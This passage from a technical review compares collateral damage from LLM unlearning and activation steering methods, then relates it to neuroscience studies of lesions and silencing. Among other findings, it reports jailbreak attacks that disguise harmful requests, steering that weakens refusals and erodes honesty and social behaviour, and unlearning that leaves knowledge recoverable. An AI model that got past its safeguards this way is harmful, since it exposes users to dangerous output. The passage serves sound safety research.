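The curves also changed during training. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily from each saved version of the model to the next, while with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. An engineer's choice of method could therefore depend on whether they compared early or late versions.

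Some of the difference between methods may reflect how strongly they suppress the target more than how precisely, since the methods that suppressed it most also tended to cause more damage to distant knowledge. A fairer comparison would stop each method once it had removed the same amount of target knowledge, then measure the damage at different distances from the target.

The answer key could also distort the comparison, because the correct option is B or C in 82 percent of the questions. A badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44 percent, while one that always chose A would score 10 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance does not affect the measured loss, because both models answer the same questions. Their argument holds only if unlearning does not change which letters a model prefers.

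They also found that accuracy was much lower on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest Wikipedia articles. They conclude that the methods mainly suppress particular wording and leave the underlying concept largely intact. But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, since experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model wrote the new ones from the Wikipedia articles. RMU's training examples were also papers, not WMDP questions, so the model cannot simply have learned to fail those exact questions.

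### Is the method or the model responsible?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the test on other models, applying ELM to Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU to Llama 3 and Zephyr. For each method, the curves had almost the same shape and height in every model. Changing the method altered the curve much more than changing the model did, which suggests that the method is a main cause of the differences.

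The evidence covers four model families, but two of them are not independent, because Zephyr-7B is a further-trained version of Mistral-7B. Only two models can be compared for RMU, and most of the eight methods have no such comparison.

Similar curves also don't rule out overlap that all the models share. Suppose the loss at distance x equals the method's strength multiplied by the overlap between the target and concepts at that distance. If the overlap is the same in every model, each method will produce the same curve in all of them, even though overlap determines the curve's shape. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they could well develop similar overlaps between virology and immunology. This would also explain why all eight methods do the most harm near the target.

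Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on data that relate the same topics in different ways, then applying the same unlearning method to each model. If the curves changed with the training data, overlap would be part of the cause.

### Choosing different text to forget

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) kept the model and unlearning method fixed and varied the forget set. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subject domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. After removing each of the 100 sets separately, they measured how well the model predicted the forgotten passages, other passages from the same domain, and passages from distant domains.

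They measured the perplexity ratio, which is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last four columns come from a separate multiple-choice test of the same unlearned models, with questions based on the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio, main test | Perplexity ratio, question test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
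|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Distant domains | 2.42 | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The damage shrinks with distance on both measures but does not disappear. To compare it with the intended forgetting, Su and colleagues use a collateral ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio of the tested passages) / log(perplexity ratio of the forget set).

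A ρ of 0 means no collateral loss, and a ρ of 1 means as much loss on the tested passages as on the forget set. The averages in the main test give a ρ of about 0.81 (log 3.80 / log 5.20) for the same domain and about 0.54 (log 2.42 / log 5.20) for distant domains. These figures only approximate the typical ratio, because Su and colleagues calculate ρ separately for each pair of sets.

The equivalent ratios for accuracy are much lower, at 0.39 (3.6/9.3) for the same domain and 0.31 (2.9/9.3) for distant domains. The slightly different perplexity figures in the question test do not explain the gap, because they give ratios of 0.78 and 0.52.

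A likely reason is that perplexity depends on every word in a passage. Gradient ascent had no retain set here, so it could make the model worse at predicting ordinary prose without removing many facts. A model can also become less certain of an answer and still rank it first. The accuracy figures are therefore closer to what a user would notice, but the same-domain loss exceeds the distant loss by only 0.7 points, so a shift of a point or two in either would change the comparison considerably.

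The forgetting was also weak. After unlearning, the model still answered 52 percent of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly.

Su and colleagues tested two other methods and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. In all six combinations, the average perplexity ratio was highest for the forget set and lowest for distant domains, but its size varied greatly. Gradient ascent multiplied the forget set's perplexity by 12.85 on Qwen and by 5.20 on Llama. With NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on its own predictions after weakening the unwanted words, the ratio was between 1.05 and 1.65. The amount of damage therefore depends on the method, and the base model can also make a large difference.

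The researchers then tried to predict the collateral ratio before any unlearning. The best single predictor was the distance between the average embedding of the forget set and that of the tested passages. These embeddings came from a separate small model, so the prediction did not depend on the internal states of Llama or Qwen. This supports the idea that relationships in the text itself, which many models would learn, partly determine where damage occurs.

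The accuracy of such predictions is less clear. In the main results for domains outside the predictor's training data, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A follow-up on Llama, supposedly with the same procedure, gave only 0.54 to 0.59. Embedding distance alone achieved 0.35 to 0.60. The predictions may help engineers choose which forget sets to examine first, but they can't replace testing the unlearned model. Su and colleagues also did not test RMU, whose damage might follow a different pattern.

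### Specifying what the model should keep

A forget set shows what to remove but not where the removal should stop. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes under-forgetting, where the model still reveals the knowledge when asked in a different way, from over-forgetting, where it loses knowledge it should have kept.

One of their targets was a set of 25 facts about the 1986 disaster in which the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. They asked the model about each fact directly, in reverse, and indirectly without naming the shuttle. They also asked about things it should retain, including the shuttle's first flight, other shuttles, and unrelated accidents. Some harmless questions shared only a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed. Others had only the same form as the questions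 about the target.

Each method was trained on two versions of the data. The coarse version had only direct questions about the disaster and a retain set of questions on related topics. The fine version, called SUITE, added reverse questions and more precise examples of what to keep. The table shows the results for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. A target fact counts as recoverable if the model reveals it in response to any version of the question. PDU treats unlearning as a problem with explicit constraints, while JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse questions in the forget set and to keep its original output on the retain set.

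| Method | Recoverable facts, coarse data | Recoverable facts, fine data | Accuracy on retained knowledge, coarse data | Accuracy on retained knowledge, fine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
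| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Better data reduced GradDiff's collateral loss from 27 points to 6 with the same model and target, so the method alone doesn't determine the ripple curve. The curves that Rinberg and colleagues measured could look alike partly because the training data were similar.

With the coarse data, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge closely related to the target. The original model correctly answered 44 percent of questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster. After unlearning, this fell to zero with GradDiff, RMU, JensUn and JensUn++, to 16 percent with NPO, and to 12 percent with PDU. The coarse retain set had no questions of this kind, so nothing in the training distinguished other facts about the shuttle from facts about the disaster.

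RMU did little damage overall but failed to remove the facts. With the coarse data, the model revealed only 4 percent of them in answer to direct questions, but 80 percent once the researchers included indirect ones. Its behavior changed when a prompt contained the word "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when the same word was in lower case. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it repeated "Answer" over and over. A low collateral loss can therefore be a sign that the method has only changed how the model responds to a particular word and left the knowledge in place.

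Dahal and colleagues found a similar weakness in NPO. On Llama 3, NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions but only 0.209 on reversed ones. Knowledge can also return after further training, so even a model that passes all these tests may not have lost it permanently.

When Peleg and colleagues removed four topics one after another, JensUn++ gave the best balance between removing the targeted facts and retaining other knowledge. In the Llama model, the share of targeted facts that could be recovered fell from 95 to 3 percent, while accuracy on retained knowledge fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. Accuracy on topics too distant to appear in training fell from 57.2 to 54.6 percent, so the protection extended beyond the training examples. Accuracy fell most on the questions closest to the removed topics, from 44.0 to 38.7 percent in Llama and from 38.7 to 29.3 percent in a Ministral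 model.

The same researchers designed both the method and the test behind these results, and they tuned the settings on one of the four topics. They also removed 25 facts at a time. Listing which facts to remove and which to keep is much easier for a shuttle disaster than for dangerous biology, where the same fact may belong on both lists.

### When engineers want the effect to spread

Sometimes the forget set contains only a sample of what the model should lose. Developers can't list every harmful request, so they need unlearning to affect requests related to the ones they list. This spread is part of the target function, as are the logical consequences of an edit.

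The 2024 paper *From Theft to Bomb-Making* found this kind of spread in models under jailbreak attack, in which users disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safeguards. After models unlearned harmful answers using only 100 training examples, the success rate of attacks with other harmful questions fell from over 70 percent to under 10 percent. A model that unlearned how to commit theft could also become less able to explain how to make a bomb. The researchers suggest that harmful answers share steps, patterns of wording and internal representations.

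The model may still have the knowledge, though. It could have learned to avoid a style of answer common to harmful instructions, which would also make the attacks fail. The result is better evidence of safer behaviour than of wider forgetting.

Unlearning can also affect harmless answers that share a style with the forget set's answers. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts built around generic patterns in those answers and reports preliminary evidence that knowledge holes also exist in models that handle both images and text. The paper also suggests, without testing this, that unlearning images of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

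An engineer cannot use semantic distance alone to decide how far the effect of unlearning should spread. Instructions for making a bomb may be closer in meaning to a chemistry lesson than to instructions for theft, yet the engineer wants to suppress both sets of instructions and keep the lesson.

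## Activation steering: how one direction changes many behaviours

Activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so an engineer can adjust the steering's strength or switch it off, as a clinician can with an electrode. Steering usually targets a general habit, such as giving short answers or asking for clarification, rather than a fact or a topic.

### Computing a direction

Engineers usually find a steering direction by comparing prompts that bring out a behaviour with prompts that suppress it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. They recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences within the pairs:

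d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻), v = d / ‖d‖.

Here h⁺ is the activation on a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and h⁻ is the activation on a prompt that suppresses it. Dividing d by its length gives the unit-length steering direction v.

Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it keeps every difference the pairs share. If the prompts that call for initiative also tend to call for longer answers, v will contain both. Steering with v can then have the collateral effect of changing answer length, even if the model represents initiative and length separately.

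### Adding a direction and projecting it out

To strengthen a behaviour, an engineer adds the direction to the activation vector h:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the behaviour. The engineer can also remove the direction by projecting it out:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Suppose a later layer's readout for some other behaviour is h·r. Addition changes that readout by α(r·v), and projection changes it by −(h·v)(r·v). Both changes are zero if r is perpendicular to v. Otherwise, addition shifts the readout by the same amount on every input, including inputs unrelated to the target behaviour, while the shift from projection depends on how far h already extends along v. In the earlier example with two directions at 60 degrees, projecting out the first removed a quarter of the second feature's signal. Adding the first direction at strength 1 would have raised the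 second feature's readout by 0.5.

Projection can also disturb activations on inputs that do not show the target behaviour, because their component along v is rarely exactly zero. One variant therefore sets this component to its average over examples without the behaviour.

Steering with a small strength α has little effect, while a large α produces activations unlike any from the model's training, and the text breaks down. Ong and colleagues measured α as a fraction of the typical length of the activation vector. For each behaviour, they looked for the widest range of α that kept the text fluent and not too repetitive. The limit was between 0.8 and 6 percent of that length in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, but between 30 and 80 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. A strength that works in one model could therefore ruin the output of another.

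The choice of layer also matters, because an early layer may not yet represent the behaviour, and after a late layer few layers remain to act on the change. Ong and colleagues steered near the middle of each model, for example at layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.

### Measuring every side effect

Researchers have usually checked only a handful of behaviours for side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues steered each of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the effect on all the others. The behaviours include empathy, the use of analogies, caution with numbers and the detection of harmful intent.

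They used 96 prompts, split equally among six kinds of task, such as coding, creative writing and emotional support. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers at each of five strengths, spread evenly over the usable range, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. They multiplied the average slope M by the width w of the range of strengths:

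Δ = wM.

If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, and the usable strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, then Δ is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. This is the change in score between the strongest steering against the steered behaviour and the strongest steering towards it. Starting from the unsteered model and steering in only one direction would change the score by about half as much.

Steering reliably changed the target behaviour for 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Steering with these directions also caused statistically significant changes in 33 to 50 percent of the other behaviours tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects per direction. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The table shows some of the largest side effects in Gemma-3-4B.

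| Steered behaviour | Affected behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Volunteering unrequested suggestions | +1.09 |
| Driving towards a practical solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what the user asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security measures to code | Volunteering unrequested suggestions | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Keeping explanations simple for novices | +0.89 |

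To test whether any push of this size would change a model's behaviour, the researchers steered with random directions at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. Scores moved by only about 0.007 points. This control was small, with six combinations and one random seed, but the effects were so much smaller than the main results that random disturbance is unlikely to explain those results.

The scores are less certain. A second language model ranked a sample of answers in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated 15 important behaviours without seeing the scores, the ratings reached the required level of agreement on only four. The matrix is therefore better evidence of which behaviours move together, as scored by language models, than of how large a change a reader would notice.

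### One pattern behind many side effects

In each of the three models, a single axis explained about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix. It would have explained all of it if every direction affected the other behaviours in the same proportions, differing only in overall strength and sign. The axis runs from terse to elaborate. Directions at one end increase short, punchy answers, while those at the other increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching.

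After the researchers removed the influence of answer length on the scores, a single axis still explained 71 to 76 percent of the variation in the measured effects. Length accounted for at most 19 percent, so the pattern was not simply due to the judge giving longer answers higher scores for many behaviours. Overlap between the definitions of the behaviours does not explain the pattern either, because in unsteered text the main axis explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation in scores.

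Many of these side effects may thus be a single effect. A direction's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it lengthened the model's answers, and longer answers have more room for examples and suggestions. Contrasting prompts could produce this pattern if most of them also differed in how much detail they called for.

Between 43 and 50 percent of the significant effects were due more to other patterns than to the axis. In the Gemma models, these included most of the effects on core safety behaviours, so an engineer who corrected only for length would miss them.

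### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Engineers who want to predict side effects often calculate the cosine similarity between two steering directions. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, they expect steering one behaviour to leave the other unchanged. But steering one behaviour often affects the other more than the reverse, and cosine similarity can't capture this difference because its value is the same whichever behaviour they steer.

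In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs like these in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where both effects were significant. When they split the prompts in half at random, almost all of these pairs had the same signs in both halves. Any symmetric measure must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in such a pair.

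Steering toward one behaviour can strengthen a second even when steering toward the second weakens the first, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction later layers use to detect it. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering directions v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and later layers detect them with r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Adding v_A raises B by r_B·v_A = 0.5, while adding v_B lowers A by 0.5, since r_A·v_B = −0.5. The two steering directions have a cosine similarity of zero, so anyone predicting side effects from that alone would expect none.

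In the three models, raw cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 percent. Asymmetry accounts for only part of this weakness. When two directions affect each other with opposite signs, a symmetric measure gets only one of the signs right. If it made no other mistakes, it would still get the sign right for 87 to 91 percent of the effects in pairs where each direction affects the other. Similarity to the direction for refusing requests was no better as a safety check, since directions that overlapped little with it affected refusals about as much as the others did.

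The researchers' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. They first trained a linear probe for each behaviour, a vector r that predicts the behaviour's score from the activations a few layers after the steering point. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering point. Both came from one or two thousand unsteered answers. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

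r_j · (Wv_i).

Swapping i and j gives a different calculation, so the two predictions can have opposite signs.

For newly steered behaviours, the forecast's ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the correct sign in 68 to 78 percent, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

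But the sign of the cosine was right in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no significant difference between the methods. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also works for behaviours without a reliable steering direction. However, it is poor at identifying the largest side effects. Listing the behaviours that respond most to steering in general works better, though an engineer has to measure many directions to make the list.

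### Side effects on safety

A shift towards longer answers may do less harm than a shift in honesty or moral judgement. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) used 18 existing sets of test questions to look for shifts of the second kind. It applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods project a direction out, and three add one. The methods targeted hallucination (making up or contradicting information), social bias and, as a test of robustness, the refusal of harmful requests.

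They measured collateral effects with a quantity they call entanglement:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²].

Here y_d is the model's score on test d before steering, y′_d is its score afterwards, and the sum runs over the n tests outside the target. If n is 2 and the scores change by 3 and 4 points, E is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and stops gains from cancelling losses.

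The table gives the average entanglement in percentage points across the three models and five methods. It leaves out political views because a shift in either direction is neither better nor worse.

| Area affected | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias | Weakening refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
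| Hallucination | target | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bias | 2.9 | target | 2.8 |
| Refusals | 0.8 | 0.7 | target |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Social behaviour here means not flattering users, not posing as human, not favouring the developer's own products and not prolonging conversations needlessly. These averages include methods that hardly affected their target, and individual cases were much worse, with social behaviour declining by as much as 76 percent. Weakening refusals reduced performance on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26 percent, but the effect varied by model and was sometimes negligible.

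Of the 990 changes measured outside the target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84 percent of the sum of squared changes. Steering also caused side effects without improving the target behaviour much. Steering against bias, for example, closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score but changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two models.

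Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political views by up to 28 percent to the left and Llama's by up to 25 percent to the right. The models often failed to choose either of the two opinions offered, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead. A shift in these probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the model would express a different opinion in conversation.

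The side effects of steering can depend as much on how the direction is computed as on the behaviour it targets. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also made it contradict text supplied in the prompt less often, while another made it do so more often. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement improved its score by up to 21 percent, but two of the methods also made it more biased and more prone to unsupported claims. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but did not test this.

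Reasoning scores barely changed, but the tests may have been insensitive. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Llama scored 26 percent without steering, about the same as guessing among four options, so steering could hardly lower its score. The short tests asked for a single letter, which gives errors little chance to build up. The researchers had also rejected settings that changed the model's ordinary output too much.

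Stronger steering can damage reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, found that plain addition lowered Gemma-2-9B's performance on general benchmarks by 10 to 20 percent at strengths that substantially affected the target.

### Limiting the change

One of the simplest remedies is the filter in SteeringSafety, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on ordinary instructions. It rejects any combination of layer and steering strength whose average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, exceeds 0.1. For example, steering that shifts two equally likely words to 71 and 29 percent produces a divergence of about 0.1.

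When Siu and colleagues removed the filter, steering became more effective at reducing hallucination and weakening refusals, but entanglement, their measure of side effects, often more than doubled. The filter therefore reduces side effects partly by limiting the intended effect. It also checks only the first token of the answer, so it can miss a change that appears later, such as flattery in the last sentence.

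Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the intended effect fixed and look for the least disruptive way to achieve it. With the activation vector h scaled to length 1, their method, COAST, finds the new vector x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

on condition that x also has length 1 and x·v equals a chosen value. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, and it plays much the same part as C in knowledge editing. Directions that the model uses heavily cost more to disturb. If Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a shift of 0.1 costs 0.04 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second.

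In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of disturbance rose, with correlations below −0.9. These correlations are weak evidence that the weighting is right, because stronger steering would both raise almost any measure of disturbance and lower accuracy. Comparing methods at the same effect on the target is a better test, and in that comparison accuracy was up to 20 percent higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST may protect rare behaviours less well, because Σ gives little weight to directions that are seldom active in ordinary text.

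### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering leaves most prompts unsteered. The model compares each prompt's activations with a condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity is on the required side of a threshold. Siu and colleagues found that this usually kept the stronger effect of unfiltered steering while reducing entanglement. For hallucination, conditional steering was typically the most effective of the three settings and caused only slightly more entanglement than filtered steering.

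Conditional steering worked less well for bias. The researchers say this is because questions about bias resemble ordinary instructions, so the steering switched on too often. But in Llama, the condition had separated questions about implicit bias from ordinary instructions almost perfectly during calibration, so the errors may have come from kinds of prompt that the calibration did not include.

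Even when the steering was conditional, steering Llama to avoid contradicting the supplied text made it more biased, worse at moral judgement and more willing to answer harmful requests. Conditional steering controls which prompts receive the direction, but it doesn't make the direction more precise. A user whose question triggers the steering still gets all its side effects. Entanglement scores may not reflect these effects, because the scores come from tests outside the target behaviour, where the steering should mostly be off.

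### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can find more precise directions. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. An engineer can then adjust one or a few features instead of adding an average difference in activations between prompts, which may combine many features.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) tested whether sparsity itself helps by comparing two autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on their features. An L1 penalty, based on absolute values, pushes many features to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty, based on squares, mostly just makes them smaller. Both versions could steer towards the target, but the L2 version caused up to 4.9 times as much movement relative to other behaviours. The L1 version had the advantage in all three models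 tested. The researchers measured this movement as distances between internal representations, so the result does not show how much the models' text changed.

*CorrSteer* (2025) steers models using sparse features that correlate with success on a task, and reports how many answers changed. On MMLU, one version of the method changed 879 of Gemma-2 2B's answers, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and reached similar accuracy. On average, 697 of the 879 answers improved and 182 got worse. The balance was poorer on a harder version of MMLU, where 51 answers improved and 40 got worse, and on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound unsafe, where 16 improved and 17 got worse. These counts cover only the task that the researchers were trying to improve, and the effects on other behaviours could be larger or smaller.

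## When a side effect is evidence of a shared part

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour changed twenty others. These behaviours may share part of the network, but at least three other explanations predict the same result. The same alternatives apply when neuroscientists infer, as they often do, that brain region X contributes to both ability A and ability B because disturbing X impairs both.

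The disturbance may have spread to a neighbouring part that serves B, or deprived a downstream part of the input it needs to serve B. Either could explain the fluency loss under thalamic stimulation. Alternatively, B may be the harder task, in which case damage almost anywhere would impair it.

The explanations predict different results. If the disturbance spread beyond its target, a more precise intervention should spare B. If a downstream part lost its input, B may recover once that part adjusts to the loss. If B is just harder, an equally strong disturbance elsewhere should impair B about as much.

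### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

Some of the best evidence about lost input comes from an experiment described in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and his team had trained rats to press a lever in a set pattern. When they injected part of the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, the rats could no longer do the task. During one injection Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so he decided to destroy the area with a toxin. Ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage.

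Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied this discrepancy in detail in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). Their rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, with a target interval that was usually 700 milliseconds. A trial was successful if the interval was within 20 percent of the target. Muscimol sharply reduced the success rate in five rats and disrupted their paw movements. In an earlier study, rats with permanent lesions had performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days after surgery, even though the lesions were larger than the area the researchers estimated the drug had silenced.

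Activating the motor cortex had a similar effect. In five other rats, the researchers used light to stimulate neurons there. The stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move, but it still disrupted the lever presses. The motor cortex could therefore interfere with a skill that did not depend on it.

The researchers then turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better known. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which appears to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds did not sing for a day. On the second day, their songs were much the same as before the operation.

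Silencing Nif with muscimol had a very different effect. Five birds began singing within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as those of young birds starting to learn, or of adults without HVC. To check whether the drug had spread to HVC, the researchers injected the same dose 0.3 to 0.5 mm above Nif, closer to HVC. That injection did not change the songs, so spread is an unlikely explanation.

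Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC, which is downstream of Nif, while they destroyed Nif on one side in 11 birds. They based most of their analysis on the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, the time it took to regain about 63 percent of the lost activity. Some of the birds' first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and by the third day HVC's activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings.

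HVC's activity changed more in birds whose lesions had destroyed more of Nif, with correlations of about −0.9. Injury from the electric current used to make the lesions does not explain these changes well.

A simulation suggested how HVC might recover. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each of which triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity moved more slowly along the chain and often stopped early. When the neurons gradually became easier to excite, the chain worked again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

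The case for lost input is stronger in birds than in rats, because nobody had identified the downstream circuit that the rats needed. But the main bird recordings come from only four animals, which sang while they recovered, so practice may have helped. Practice can't explain the recovery of the birds with lesions on both sides, because after the lesions they did not sing until their songs had returned to normal.

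### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive if it contributes information or computation that a behaviour requires and that is not available elsewhere. A permissive region contributes no such information, but the behaviour fails if the region's activity suddenly stops. Nif appears to be permissive for songs that a bird already knows, but it may be instructive when a young bird learns its song by imitation.

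A unit in an artificial network can be permissive too. Suppose unit s carries a signal that varies between −1 and 1, while unit p outputs 5 on every input and so carries no information about the signal. A later unit calculates s + p − 4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. It normally outputs s + 1, which preserves the signal. If an engineer sets p to zero, the later unit calculates s − 4, which is always negative, so it outputs zero and the signal is lost.

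The engineer can avoid this mistake by fixing p at its average value, 5, which changes nothing. Fixing a unit at its average removes any information its variation carries but keeps its usual output level. If setting the unit to zero causes a side effect but fixing it at its average does not, the unit was probably permissive.

Permanent brain lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. An animal may recover because the lost region was never instructive, or because another region learned to perform its function. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, developed a three-stage test to distinguish these possibilities. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a striped pattern, and used light to silence the primary visual cortex.

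| Stage | When the visual cortex was silent | Result | Prediction for the last stage if the cortex is permissive | Prediction for the last stage if it is instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | On a third of trials, for six days | Mice needed much higher contrast to see the pattern | | |
| Persistent | Throughout each session, for six days | Detection largely recovered | | |
| Intermittent again | On a third of trials | The impairment returned | No impairment, because downstream regions have adjusted | Impairment returns |

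The mice did as well in the first fifth of a persistent session as at the end of the previous one. If a downstream adjustment had reversed before the last stage because the visual cortex was active between sessions, it should also have reversed between persistent sessions, and the mice should have begun each one badly and then improved. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally instructs this behaviour, and that mice switch to another source of information when the visual cortex is unavailable for long enough.

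This conclusion is plausible but not certain. Sessions lasted 57 minutes on average, so the first fifth took about 11 minutes, and an adjustment faster than that could have gone unnoticed. In recordings from three mice, persistent light reduced the cortex's activity by about three-quarters, so the remaining activity might have contributed to the recovery. However, seven other mice partly recovered even after the researchers had removed their visual cortex.

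Silencing and lesions are also difficult to compare for other reasons. The mice without a visual cortex also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, so the damage extended beyond the cortex. Quintana and colleagues also cite a study in which mice regained the ability to tell tones apart within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but not while it was silenced for an equally long time. Lesions may trigger forms of compensation that silencing does not.

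Silencing can also activate other cells. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which animals received cocaine in a particular place. Researchers then silenced the cells that had been active there, which made up 6 percent of the cells in one part of the hippocampus. Previously quiet cells became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. The change in behaviour could have come from the silenced cells, the newly active ones or both.

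### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use dissociations to test whether two abilities depend on the same part. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. Henry Molaison, for example, could no longer form lasting memories of events but still got better at mirror tracing.

A single dissociation may reflect only a difference in difficulty. Suppose tasks A and B rely on exactly the same tissue, but A requires 80 percent of it to be intact and B requires only 50 percent. Damage that leaves 60 percent intact would then prevent A but not B.

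A double dissociation requires a second case in which damage elsewhere impairs B and spares A. That could not happen in this example, because any damage severe enough to eliminate B would also eliminate A. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two abilities do not depend on exactly the same parts.

Two abilities may share a part even if each can be impaired without the other. If ability A needs parts X and Z while ability B needs Y and Z, damage to X will impair only A and damage to Y will impair only B (a double dissociation), yet damage to Z will impair both. A large lesion could also impair both abilities by destroying X and Y without touching Z, so a joint decline is only weak evidence of a shared part.

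Researchers can test whether B is more fragile by causing a similar disturbance elsewhere. When Quintana and colleagues removed cortex that processes touch, mice lost far less of their vision than after removal of the visual cortex, so surgery alone did not explain the loss. The random steering directions that Ong and colleagues tried served the same purpose. Such a control makes general fragility a less likely explanation, but the original disturbance could still have spread or cut off a downstream part's input.

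### Fat-handed interventions

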